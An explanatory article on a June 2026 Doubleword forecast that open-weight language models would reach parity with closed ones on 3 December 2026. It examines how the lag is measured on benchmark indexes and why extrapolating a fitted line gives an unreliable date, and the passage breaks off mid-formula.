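# Doubleword's prediction of a frontier open LLM on 3 December 2026

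## What Doubleword predicted, and what the words mean

Doubleword's prediction is a forecast from June 2026 that freely downloadable AI language models would catch up with the best commercial ones on 3 December 2026. Jamie Dborin, who made the forecast, is a founder of Doubleword, a London company that runs such models for paying customers. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) uses scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, fits a line to the time by which downloadable models had trailed, and extends it to zero. The forecast did not come true. On that day, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI writer Sebastian Raschka, put the best downloadable model at a level that a commercial model had reached 93 days earlier.

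### The post and its reversal

Dborin had seen a chart circulating on Twitter and wanted to investigate it. The chart showed how many months downloadable models lagged behind closed ones, which customers can use only through the owner's service. The lag on a given date is the number of months since a closed model first reached the best downloadable model's score on that date. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) rebuilt a chart of this kind in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using scores collected on 17 June 2026. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 51 points. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, so the lag was 3.4 months. A lag of zero would mean that the best downloadable model had caught up with the best closed one.

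In Dborin's reading, the lag had been shrinking reliably since around summer 2024. The fitted line reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after the post was written. Dborin then recommended that readers liquidate their pensions and fly to a remote island to live out the last months of civilisation in peace, and followed this with a one-word line, "Except."

Dborin then takes most of the forecast back, saying that a single index gives an incomplete picture of what models can do. When Dborin repeated the exercise on eighteen sets of scores, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. "So maybe the open source apocalypse won't happen yet," Dborin wrote. Depending on the measure, one could predict parity by Christmas, or a lag that stays near five months and might even be growing.

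Dborin did not firmly hold the date in the title. He attached no probability to it, named no laboratory that might deliver the model, and spent the second half of the post on a calculation that weighs against it. The title also predicts the release of a model, whereas the line only describes a quantity falling to zero. The fairest reading is that the post demonstrates how extending a straight line on a popular chart gives a startling date that a second look at the data does not support. Few people who saw only the headline could have known this. Doubleword's post is undated, but by 22 June 2026 the forum Hacker News had a link to it under that headline, with one point and no comments.

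Others made the same extrapolation in earnest. A month later, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, said in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that the lag had shrunk from ten months to four and would soon disappear.

### What Doubleword sells

Doubleword works on inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it. Dborin founded the company, originally called TitanML, with Meryem Arik and Fergus Finn before ChatGPT appeared. Dborin and Finn were then postdoctoral researchers at University College London, and they had noticed that their techniques for compressing models, which came from quantum machine learning, could also improve inference. In *Doubleword raises $12M Series A led by Dawn Capital*, Arik (2025) described a product for large firms that wanted to run open or proprietary models on their own machines.

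Within a year the business had changed. Doubleword's *llms.txt* (2026), a company profile from March of that year, describes a cloud service for large jobs that can wait an hour or a day, such as processing documents or generating training data. It lists only downloadable models. Customers pay by the token, a number that stands for a word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens.

Doubleword's advertising uses the same index as its forecast. On one page the company promises the "same intelligence" for up to 99% less money, and cites the Artificial Analysis index to support the claim of equal intelligence. On its home page in November 2026, Doubleword compared the downloadable GLM-5.3, which scored 44.8 points, with what it called the closed source equivalent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 47. A billion input tokens and a billion output tokens cost $5,800 in total with GLM-5.3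 and $24,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The software company .txt, a Doubleword partner, says that both firms began from the same bet, "that the future runs on open-source models".

Doubleword therefore gains when buyers believe that the lag is short and getting shorter. That is a good reason to check Dborin's calculations but a weak reason to dismiss them. The scores are public, yaroslavvb published the code for a similar chart, and a post written only to sell inference would have left out everything from "Except" onward.

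### Open weights and open source

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them, using enormous amounts of text, until the model produces good continuations. The trained weights are stored in a very large file. Anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. They can also alter it by training it further on new data, which is called fine-tuning and is explained in Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download the file, while the developer of a closed (or proprietary) model keeps it and sells the model's answers.

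"Open source" and "open weights" strictly mean different things, but Dborin's post, which has "open source" in its title, uses them interchangeably. In software, open source means that a user may study, change and share a program and has the source code needed to do so. The equivalent for a model was not obvious, because its weights come from training and nobody wrote them by hand. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* is one answer, from the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that approves open source licences. It requires the software that prepared the training data, the software that ran the training, the weights, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Data that the developer cannot share, such as medical records, may stay private, but the developer must describe it closely enough that, for example, a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure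 from its own patients.

The treatment of data was the most disputed part. Some critics wanted all training data released, arguing that without it nobody can fully reproduce or inspect a model. The Open Source Initiative replied that this rule would limit open source AI to a niche of models that can be trained on open data alone.

Even this compromise excludes most well-known downloadable models. Volunteers who tested the definition passed Pythia, OLMo and three others, and failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral, which lacked required components or came with incompatible legal terms. Two months after Dborin's post, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe the definition requires. The Open Source Initiative points out that without the training code or intermediate versions of a model, an outside auditor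 cannot retrace how the model was made or find the stage at which a bias entered.

Taken literally, Dborin's title sets a far harder condition than the chart behind it, which tracked open-weight models. But "open source" is commonly used loosely to mean open weights. Artificial Analysis says in its *Benchmarking Methodology* that it prefers "open weights" because many of the licences don't meet the full definition of open source, yet one of its comparison pages calls a model open source if its weights can be downloaded.

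### Benchmarks, the frontier and the Intelligence Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Artificial Analysis is known for running many benchmarks on many models under the same conditions. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron began the project in 2023, after Hill-Smith had trouble choosing a model for a legal assistant, according to AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation*. The firm also sells advice and custom tests to technology providers and organisations adopting AI. It says it has tested more than 500 models.

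Its headline number is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In version 5.0.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out, four categories count for a quarter each: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Nine benchmarks fill them (Dborin worked from an earlier version with a different mix), and they differ a good deal in kind:

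- Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. A suite of automatic tests passes or fails each attempt, and the model makes three attempts at every task.
- AA-Omniscience puts 3,000 factual questions, and gives separate credit for right answers and for not inventing wrong ones.
- AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that run over several weeks, with thousands of source files. Other language models grade the resulting documents, partly against a checklist and partly by comparing two models' work side by side.

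Because the index combines different categories into one number, two models with equal scores may have different strengths, and a model can raise its score by improving at coding alone. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index "has limitations and may not apply directly to every use case" and that it mainly tests text in English, but maintains that no other single measure is more useful for comparing models. Dborin's informal reason for relying on the index was that its ranking tends to agree with the "vibe" that people get from using the models.

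The frontier is the best score that any publicly available model of a given kind has reached so far. Open-weight and closed models have separate frontiers, and Dborin's "frontier open source LLM" is an open-weight model that has caught up with the closed frontier. Matching an older closed model is not enough. GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.4 in June 2026, after a lag of 3.4 months, but it was still nine points behind the closed frontier, which was by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, listed by yaroslavvb at 60 points. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a score with a private model well before they release anything. A chart of public scores does not show that head start.

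### Why it matters when open models catch up

Price is the most immediate reason. Any company with the hardware can offer an open-weight model if its licence allows, so buyers can choose among hosts that didn't pay to train it. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) judged three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K2.6, MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, comparable in intelligence to leading proprietary models for one-sixth to half the price. Mint reported in August that many firms had turned to Chinese models as their AI bills multiplied, and that OpenAI and other American companies had responded by cutting prices on some of their high-end models.

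Open weights also give users control. A firm can adapt an open-weight model to its own data and run it on its own premises, and no supplier can take the model away. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* records that by 30 October 2026 the company had stopped serving some older models, including Kimi K2.6. Customers who depended on Kimi K2.6 could still download the weights and run them elsewhere, which would not be possible with a closed model that its owner had withdrawn.

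The same permanence worries people concerned with safety. The owner of a closed model can watch how customers use it, refuse dangerous requests, repair a flaw or shut the service down. Once the weights are public, other people hold copies that the developer cannot recall, and they can train the safeguards away. Mint reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he broadly supported open models but warned that people could misuse them for cyber or biological attacks. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI runs on and has invested in several open-weight companies, signed an open letter in July 2026 asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The length of the lag matters to both sides because it is roughly how long a new ability stays under the control of the company that built it.

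## Measuring how far behind open models are

Anyone with a list of models, their release dates and their scores can calculate the lag that Dborin plotted. There are four steps:

1. Put the open-weight models in order of release and keep only the record-setting ones, meaning those that scored higher than every open-weight model before them.
2. Take one of these models and note its release date, D, and its score, S.
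3. Among the closed models, find the first to score at least S, and note its release date, T.
4. Subtract. The time lag is D − T.

yaroslavvb did this in June 2026 with version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, and used that version for models of every age. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 had set a record. The largest lag among the 23 was DeepSeek V3's, the smallest was DeepSeek V4 Pro's, and GLM-5.2 was the most recent record-setter.

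| Open-weight model | Released (D) | First closed model to score as high | Released (T) | Time lag (D − T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 December 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 9.8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 66 days, or 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 103 days, or 3.4 months |

Most of the dates come from a table of models kept by Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress. The lags apply only to this index. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier.

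The formula cannot produce a negative lag, unlike a falling straight line, which eventually drops below zero. If an open-weight model beats every closed model, no closed model qualifies at step 3, so there is no T to subtract.

### Which models count as records

In step 1, a point or two can decide whether a model enters the chart. On version 4.1 of the index, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 and Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 43, so DeepSeek V4 Pro set a record. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), written in April with an older version of the index, lists Kimi K2.6 at 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52. With those scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro would not have set a record, and yaroslavvb's chart would not have included its smallest lag.

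yaroslavvb also removed one model by hand. Solar Mini, from early 2024, had a higher score on version 4.1 than any open-weight model before it, so step 1 would have kept it. But it also scored above Mixtral 8×7B, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-72B, which were stronger open models of the same period. yaroslavvb concluded that Solar Mini had never really led and left it out. Keeping it would have done more than add one doubtful point, because every later open model would have had to beat Solar Mini's score to count as a record.

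The exclusion seems right, though it rests on knowledge from outside the index. The underlying problem is that version 4.1's tests are hard enough to separate the models of 2026, so models from 2023 fail nearly all of them. If one old model answers two questions in a hundred correctly and another answers three, the second scores 50% higher because of a single answer that it may have guessed.

Small errors in old scores also cause large timing errors. If S is off by one point, T is off by the time the closed frontier took to gain that point. That is about two weeks when closed models gain two points a month, but five months when they gain a fifth of a point a month, as can happen near the bottom of the scale. The earliest lags on such a chart are therefore the least reliable, even though they look as exact as the rest.

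### Months behind and points behind

GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed frontier and scored nine points below Claude Fable 5. On a chart of scores against dates, the time lag is the horizontal distance between the open and closed frontiers, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

The speed of the closed frontier links the two. Write C(t) for the best closed score on date t, and L for the time lag. By definition, the best open-weight model has the score that the closed frontier reached L months earlier, which is C(t − L). So

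score gap = C(t) − C(t − L) ≈ g × L,

where g is the number of points that the closed frontier gained per month over that stretch. For GLM-5.2, nine points over 3.4 months gives a g of about 2.6.

That figure is only an average, because the frontier moves in jumps. Closed models first matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44 points on 17 February 2026 and GLM-5.2's 51 on 5 March, a gain of seven points in 16 days. They didn't reach 60 until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. An open model that gains seven points may therefore shorten its lag by two weeks or by months, depending on how quickly closed models gained the same points.

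This also means the gap in points can widen while the lag in time stays the same. If open models stay four months behind while the closed frontier speeds up from two points a month to three, the gap grows from eight points to twelve.

The effect is stronger on a scale without a ceiling. The testing organisation METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can do: a model's time horizon is the time a human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted METR's data and found a lag of about 4.4 months, with the horizon of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. In 4.4 months the closed horizon grows by a factor of 2 to the power 4.4/5.5, or 1.74. A closed model with a horizon of twelve hours would then be facing an open one with about seven. One doubling later, if the lag has not changed, the horizons are 24 and 14 hours, and a difference of five hours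 has become ten. (Mozilla's fit in fact has open models doubling faster, every 3.9 months, which would shrink the lag.)

The Intelligence Index has a maximum score of 100. As the best closed models approach it, each further improvement adds fewer points, so the score gap can narrow while open models remain just as many months behind. A headline that open models are "within three points" is hard to interpret without knowing how long closed models took to gain those three points.

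Epoch AI reports both the lag in months and the gap in points, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, its composite of many benchmarks. In October 2025 it put the average lag since January 2023 at three months and the average gap at about seven points. For January to May 2026 the figures were four months and eight points, so the lag had grown proportionally more than the gap.

### Looking back and looking forward

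All the lags so far are backward-looking. They measure how much earlier a closed model first reached a given open model's level. A forward-looking lag measures how long it takes for an open model to match a given closed model.

Once an open model has caught up with a closed one, the lag is the same length whether it is measured back from the open model's release or forward from the closed model's. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched it on several benchmarks, 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of seventeen benchmarks, uses this example and points out that the two measurements differ only in the date they attach to the lag. Looking back, 4.3 months was the lag in January 2025, while looking forward, it was the lag in September 2024, although nobody could have known that until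 R1 was released.

The forward-looking lag is hard to measure for recent closed models because open models may not have caught up with them yet. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, neither R1 nor any other open model had matched OpenAI's o1 models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unfamiliar machine-learning coding tasks, eleven months after o1-preview appeared. That lag was therefore known only to exceed eleven months. Leaving such cases out of a chart would bias it by making the lag appear to fall sharply towards the present, because the only recent cases left would be those where open models had caught up quickly. The backward-looking lag avoids this bias because it can be calculated in full for every record-setting open model on the day it comes out.

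The drawback of the backward-looking lag is that it doesn't reflect how well the newest closed models score. Claude Fable 5 was released a week before GLM-5.2 and widened the score gap, but GLM-5.2's lag would have been 3.4 months whether Fable had scored 60 or 90.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ widely, as an example from July 2026 shows. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just announced, with American models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. For the forward-looking lag, the article extended the Chinese trend to the estimated score of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model launched on 7 April 2026 under restricted access. The projected date was 7 March 2027, a lag of 11 months, with a 90% range of roughly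 9 to 14 months.

Dborin's chart and forecast use the backward-looking lag, which suits a buyer who wants to know how old a closed model must be for today's best open model to replace it. People worried about the spread of dangerous abilities need the forward-looking lag, which is longer in this example and depends on a separate forecast.

The backward-looking lag also grows by one day each day until a better open model appears, because S and T stay the same while the date advances. GLM-5.2 was 103 days behind on 16 June. If no open model had overtaken it by 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the lag had by then reached 133 days, or 4.4 months. Plotted daily, the lag climbs slowly and then drops suddenly at each record-setting open release.

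yaroslavvb plotted only the bottoms of the teeth, because every point sits on a release date. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.2 months was true on 24 April. By 15 June, the day before GLM-5.2's weights came out, the same model was 118 days behind. Averaged over that whole period its lag was about three months. (MiniMax-M3, which also scored 44, may have narrowly overtaken it in the meantime and trimmed the figure.) Epoch AI instead calculates the lag for every day and takes the mean, which includes the climbs. For the eighteen sets of scores in the second half of the post, Dborin took the lag once a month. Given identical scores, yaroslavvb's method will tend to produce the shortest lags of the three.

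### Choices that change the result

The procedure assumes that a model has one release date, but GLM-5.2 had two. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, records that Z.ai gave it to paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights three days later. The choice makes little difference here, as the lag is either 3.3 or 3.4 months. The gap was longer for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later Moonshot model, which launched on 24 October and had its weights published on 5 November, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The date of the weights is the better choice for a chart of open-weight models, because until then the model is available only through its owner's service, like any closed model.

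Closed models have the same ambiguity, and it can be much larger. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. An open model that matched o3 would be almost four months further behind if the lag were measured from o3's publication date instead of its release date.

The measured lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because two models seldom have exactly the same score. yaroslavvb's rule picks the first closed model at or above S. That model is usually better than the open one, so closed developers probably passed S a little earlier, and the rule understates the lag. Starting from the closed record-setter just below S overstates it. On the Intelligence Index, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* placed Kimi K3 between Claude Fable 5, released 37 days before it, and Claude Opus 4.8, released 49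 days before it, which puts the lag between 1.2 and 1.6 months. The article also fitted smooth curves to the Chinese and American scores and found them 2.9 months apart. Its author prefers the curves because they favour neither side, but concedes that they would hide a real break in the trend. If Kimi K3 was such a break, 2.9 months is too long, but if it was a lucky outlier, the shorter figures understate the lag.

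Epoch AI allows for chance in the benchmark scores. It recalculates its index on many random resamples of the results and treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. This threshold is generous to open models. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six. That two-month increase is larger than the whole change Epoch AI had reported since October.

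The first model to reach a given score is also more likely than most to have been lucky on the test, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If a closed model was lucky, T is too early and the measured lag is too long, whereas a lucky open model makes S too high and the lag too short. These errors don't necessarily cancel, and *How far behind are open models?* notes that they may favour closed models, because many benchmarks test more closed models.

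Scores also depend on the effort setting, which lets users or testers choose how long many models work through a problem before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives the setting beside the score, such as "max" for DeepSeek V4 Pro's 44. Epoch AI gives a model one score for all its settings. Testing an open model at full effort against a closed model at a lower setting would make the lag look too short. Even at full effort, models with equal scores can do different amounts of work. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 44, but MiniMax-M3 produced 24,000 tokens per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 37,000.

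The last choice is whether to count closed models that exist but that the public cannot use. The usual rule is to ignore them. Ignoring Mythos Preview made no difference to Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because Kimi K3 scored well below it and weaker closed models had matched Kimi K3 earlier. It might have made a difference on the Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5 was the first released model to match Kimi K3, on 9 June. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Kimi K3 on that index, counting it would move T back to 7 April and lengthen the lag from 37 days to 100.

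The lag could also be counted from the end of the closed model's training. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training, which they place in mid-February, and the release of Fable. They give this figure in response to the objection that open models only seem to catch up faster because closed laboratories now spend longer on safety tests. They point out that OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, 218 days after its training ended. Two cases are weak evidence, but if they are typical, the wait between training and release has become shorter, and a lag counted from the end of training would have fallen even faster than the one on Dborin's chart.

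## Fitting a line to the lag and reading off a date

Each point on a chart of lags has a date and a lag in months. Dborin drew a line of best fit, apparently through the points since summer 2024, and extended it to zero, which gave 3 December 2026. Least squares is the usual way to fit such a line, and a single division then gives the date at which it reaches zero.

### From a set of points to a date

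Write t for the date, in months from any convenient starting point, and L for the lag. A straight line has the form

L = a + b × t,

where a is the lag at t = 0 and b, the slope, is the change in the lag per month. A shrinking lag has a negative b. Whatever values a and b take, most points will lie some way above or below the line. Least squares picks the values that make the sum of the squares of those vertical distances as small as possible:

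b = Σ(t − t̄)(L − L̄) / Σ(t − t̄)² and a = L̄ − b × t̄.

Here t̄ and L̄ are the average date and average lag, and Σ means adding up over all the points. The line reaches zero when a + b × t = 0, so the crossing date is

t₀ = −a / b.

Substituting for a gives t₀ = t̄ − L̄ / b, so the line reaches zero L̄ / |b| months after t̄, the middle of the data. If the lag averages six months and shrinks by 0.35 months every month, that takes 17 months. It takes 13 months if the lag shrinks by 0.45 and 24 if it shrinks by 0.25. A shallower slope therefore delays the date by more than an equally steeper slope brings it forward. As the slope approaches zero, the date goes to infinity.

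A line needs only two points, and the lags that yaroslavvb published in June show how much the choice of points matters. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind on 26 December 2024, and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on 16 June 2026. The lag fell by 6.4 months in 17.6 months, a slope of −0.36. At that rate, it reaches zero after another 9.4 months, on 28 March 2027.

If the line ends instead at DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out 53 days before GLM-5.2 and was 2.2 months behind, the slope steepens to −0.48 and the crossing date becomes 11 September 2026. The two dates are 198 days apart, and Dborin's falls between them. Both lines are illustrations, not Doubleword's own fit. Oddly, adding GLM-5.2 pushes the projected date of parity back by half a year, even though the model raised the best open score by seven points.

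A fit through many points is steadier than this because no single model fixes either end. But the oldest and newest models still affect the slope most, since a point's influence on it is proportional to the point's distance from t̄. The oldest lags are the least reliable, and the newest can change with the next release.

### Putting a range round the date

Dborin gives a day but no interval or probability. The post doesn't report the slope, the number of points or how closely they follow the line, so a reader can't work out a range from it. Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate how wide the range might be.

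Suppose that fifteen open-weight models set records at even intervals between mid-July 2024 and mid-June 2026. Their lags shrink by 0.35 months a month along a line that reaches zero on 3 December 2026, and a typical point lies 1.5 months off the line. The delta method, a standard approximation for the error in a ratio, gives

standard error of t₀ ≈ (s / |b|) × √(1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²),

where s is the typical distance of a point from the line and n is the number of points. The second term under the root is the price of extrapolation, since it grows with the square of the distance between the crossing and the middle of the data. In this example it is almost six times the first.

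The standard error is 2.9 months, so the 95% confidence interval extends about six months either way, from late May 2026 to early June 2027. If the error follows a bell curve, the chance that the line truly crosses zero on 3 December is about 1 in 220, and the chance that it crosses within a month of that day is a little over one in four.

That range is symmetrical, which is wrong for a ratio with an uncertain denominator. The statistician E. C. Fieller published a better method in 1940. For each possible date, it tests whether the line's height differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The range consists of the dates on which it doesn't. For the same invented data, the range runs from about 10 July 2026 to about 9 September 2027, less than five months before the estimated date and more than nine months after it.

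*Ratios* (2007), a short guide to the method, distinguishes three outcomes. If the denominator differs clearly from zero, the range is bounded at both ends. If it doesn't, the method may exclude only a stretch in the middle, or nothing at all. Here the denominator is the slope, so when the data cannot rule out a flat line, a valid range for the date has no latest day.

*Momentous sprint at the 2156 Olympics?* (Tatem, Guerra and colleagues, 2004) contains such a range. It fits straight lines to a century of men's and women's winning times in the Olympic 100 metres. The women's line crosses the men's at the 2156 Games, with a 95% interval from 2064 to 2788, which is 92 years before the estimate to 632 years after it. If extended, the women's line reaches zero seconds in about 2636, well inside the interval.

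The bootstrap, which needs less algebra, draws many random resamples of the data, fits a line to each, and takes the spread of the resulting dates as the range. Epoch AI uses a version of this to forecast the closed frontier on its Capabilities Index. It resamples the underlying benchmark results 500 times, refits the trend each time, and adds the scatter of individual models around the line. Its central forecast for 3 December 2026 is 168.8 points, with a 90% band from 165.2 to 175.0. Closed models gain about 14 points a year on this index, so the band covers more than eight months of progress. A forecast of when the open and closed frontiers meet has to include the uncertainty in both trends.

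Even if the line reached zero on the right day, the release of an open-weight model that matches the frontier might also be weeks away. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models set a new record every 53 days on average between July 2024 and June 2026.

### The same procedure on another index

Epoch AI lists dated scores for well over a hundred models, so every step of the forecast can be repeated on a series other than Dborin's. Fourteen models set a new record for open-weight models on the index between 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, and 16 June 2026, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Llama 3.1-405B came out 1.1 months after the first closed model to match its score, and GLM-5.2 came out 6.9 months after.

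A least-squares line through the fourteen points shows the lag growing by 0.21 months a month, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.32, and reaching 7.9 months on 3 December 2026. Although open models are falling behind on this line, the formula −a/b still gives a date for parity, in late October 2023, because it produces a date whether the slope is positive or negative.

That interval is too narrow because the textbook calculation treats the fourteen lags as independent, but they are measured from only six closed-model release dates. The lags of four record-setters in a row, from Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025 to DeepSeek V3.2 in December, are all measured from the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. These lags of 3.3, 5.5, 6.7 and 7.5 months rise largely because each model came out later than the last. An error in one closed model's score can also shift several points together, so the fourteen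 points hold less information than fourteen independent ones would.

Each individual point is also uncertain. Epoch AI scores GLM-5.2 at 152.0, with a 90% interval from 150.2 to 154.0. The lag would be 6.1 months at the top of that interval and 8.3 months at the bottom, before allowing for any error in the closed models' scores.

Using only record-setters also distorts the fit, because it favours lucky scores and leaves out the rises in the lag between records. Recording the lag every month includes those rises, but one month's figure is often just the previous month's plus one, so twenty-four monthly readings provide fewer than twenty-four independent pieces of evidence. A bootstrap for such data should resample blocks of consecutive months, or the range it produces will be much too narrow.

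### Where the line starts

Dborin starts the line in summer 2024 because the lag on the chart begins to shrink around then. On Epoch AI's index, moving the start by three months changes whether the line shows open models catching up.

| First model in the fit | Released | Number of points | Change in lag per month | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B | 17 April 2024 | 18 | −0.19 months | February 2028 |
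| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 16 | −0.08 months | March 2031 |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 15 | +0.03 months | no future date |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 14 | +0.21 months | no future date |

The reason is that the lag fell sharply in mid-2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the closed frontier rose by only 0.3 points over the next eleven months. Qwen2-72B, which scored 125.3, was therefore 14.8 months behind when it appeared in June 2024. Six weeks later, Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0, which put it ahead of GPT-4 and several newer closed models and cut the lag to 1.1 months. The fitted line slopes down if it includes a few models from before this drop, and up if it starts just after.

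The line from April falls faster than any other in the table, but its slope of −0.19 has a standard error of 0.11, so even this line is compatible with no trend. Fieller's method therefore gives the second outcome in *Ratios*, excluding only the dates between early 2013 and 12 June 2026 at the 95% level. Any later date remains possible, however distant. So does any date before 2013, a decade before these models existed, because the true slope might be positive.

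Dborin used a different index, on which the lag peaked later, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, but the same problem applies. A line that starts at a high point picked from the chart will tend to fall more steeply than the underlying process justifies, because part of any peak is chance. The interval should also be wider than the formula gives, because the start date is itself an estimate.

Two findings from Epoch AI give some independent support for a change in 2024. Growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. But these findings measure how fast the frontier moved, and don't show that open models began to gain on it.

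Faster progress by closed models may shorten the lag even if open models aren't catching up. Epoch AI puts the pace of closed models at 6 points a year before reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and 14 points a year since. Suppose open models had always been seven points behind. The lag would have fallen from 14 months at the old pace to six months at the new one, then stopped falling. A line fitted to the lag during that change would still reach zero if extended.

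### Testing the line on earlier dates

A forecaster can test a method by hiding the latest data, fitting the method to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for progress in AI capabilities, adding the hidden observations back one at a time. Its main measure of success is the error over the following six months, which is about as far ahead as Dborin extrapolated.

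Here is the same kind of test for the lag, with every fit starting at Mixtral 8×22B in April 2024.

| Last model in the fit | Line reaches zero | Line's value at the next record | Actual lag at the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 28 January 2025 | −5.4 months | 5.3 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 30 July 2025 | −1.4 months | 5.5 months |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 16 October 2026 | 2.7 months | 5.7 months |
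| GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 | February 2028 | 3.6 months | 4.4 months |

In January 2025 the line was eight days from zero, and in July it was five days from zero. Each time, the next record-setting open model was more than five months behind, and the projected date moved later. All four projections of the lag were too low, by an average of 5.3 months. Assuming that the next lag would equal the last one gave an average error of 2.7 months.

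The test is not quite fair to someone forecasting at the time. It uses scores as of 1 September 2026, and the April 2024 start is the one most likely to make the lines fall. The first two fits also contain the cliff and very little after it. Still, the January 2025 case closely resembles Dborin's. R1 had come out 34 days after OpenAI's full o1 model, the first closed model to match it on this index, and a line fitted to the recent past put parity about a week away.

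### Whether a line is the right shape

Tatem and colleagues considered curves for the sprint times. They found no evidence that extra parameters improved significantly on straight lines, and they defended the projection on the grounds that the lines left little variation unexplained. But a curve and a line can fit the same data almost equally well and then diverge beyond it. *Universality, Limits and Predictability of Gold-Medal Performances at the Olympic Games* fitted Olympic results with a limit that times approach but never pass. In that model, women never overtake men over 100 metres, and the gap settles at about 14%. The limit for women was hard to estimate from 19 Games, so much of the result in both studies depended on the choice of shape.

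A similar forecast has failed before. In 1992, two physiologists extended lines through running records and projected that the fastest women would beat the fastest men in the marathon by 1998 (Rohrer, 2024, *Researcher bias and the enduring gap*). Women's marathon times had improved rapidly as more women got the chance to compete, but that improvement slowed abruptly in the 1980s, before the physiologists published. The gap between the men's and women's records in every Olympic running event is now about the same as it was in 1990. Rohrer blames the assumption that progress never slows and a habit of picking data that suit the claim. Tatem and colleagues, for instance, used one race every four years when they could have used many competitions.

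There are separate reasons to expect the lag between open and closed models to flatten out. It can't go below zero, but the line from DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches minus 1.3 months by 3 December. The lag may also have a floor above zero, because a developer who learns from a rival's released model still needs time to study it, train a new model, test it and publish the weights. To shrink the lag below that delay, open developers would have to make the advances themselves instead of mainly following.

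However, an open model that exactly ties with the best closed model has a lag equal to the closed model's age, not zero. Had GLM-5.2 scored 60 points and equalled Claude Fable 5, yaroslavvb's method would have recorded a lag of seven days. Closed models set records on Epoch AI's index about every 53 days between September 2024 and June 2026, and on a randomly chosen day the leader had been out for about 32 days. A tie would thus typically appear as a lag of about one month. If parity is defined as a one-month lag, the line from DeepSeek V3 to GLM-5.2 reaches it at the end of December 2026 instead of late March 2027, which is closer to the forecast.

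A curve that slows as it falls can have the form

L(t) = c + (L₁ − c) × e^(−k(t − t₁)),

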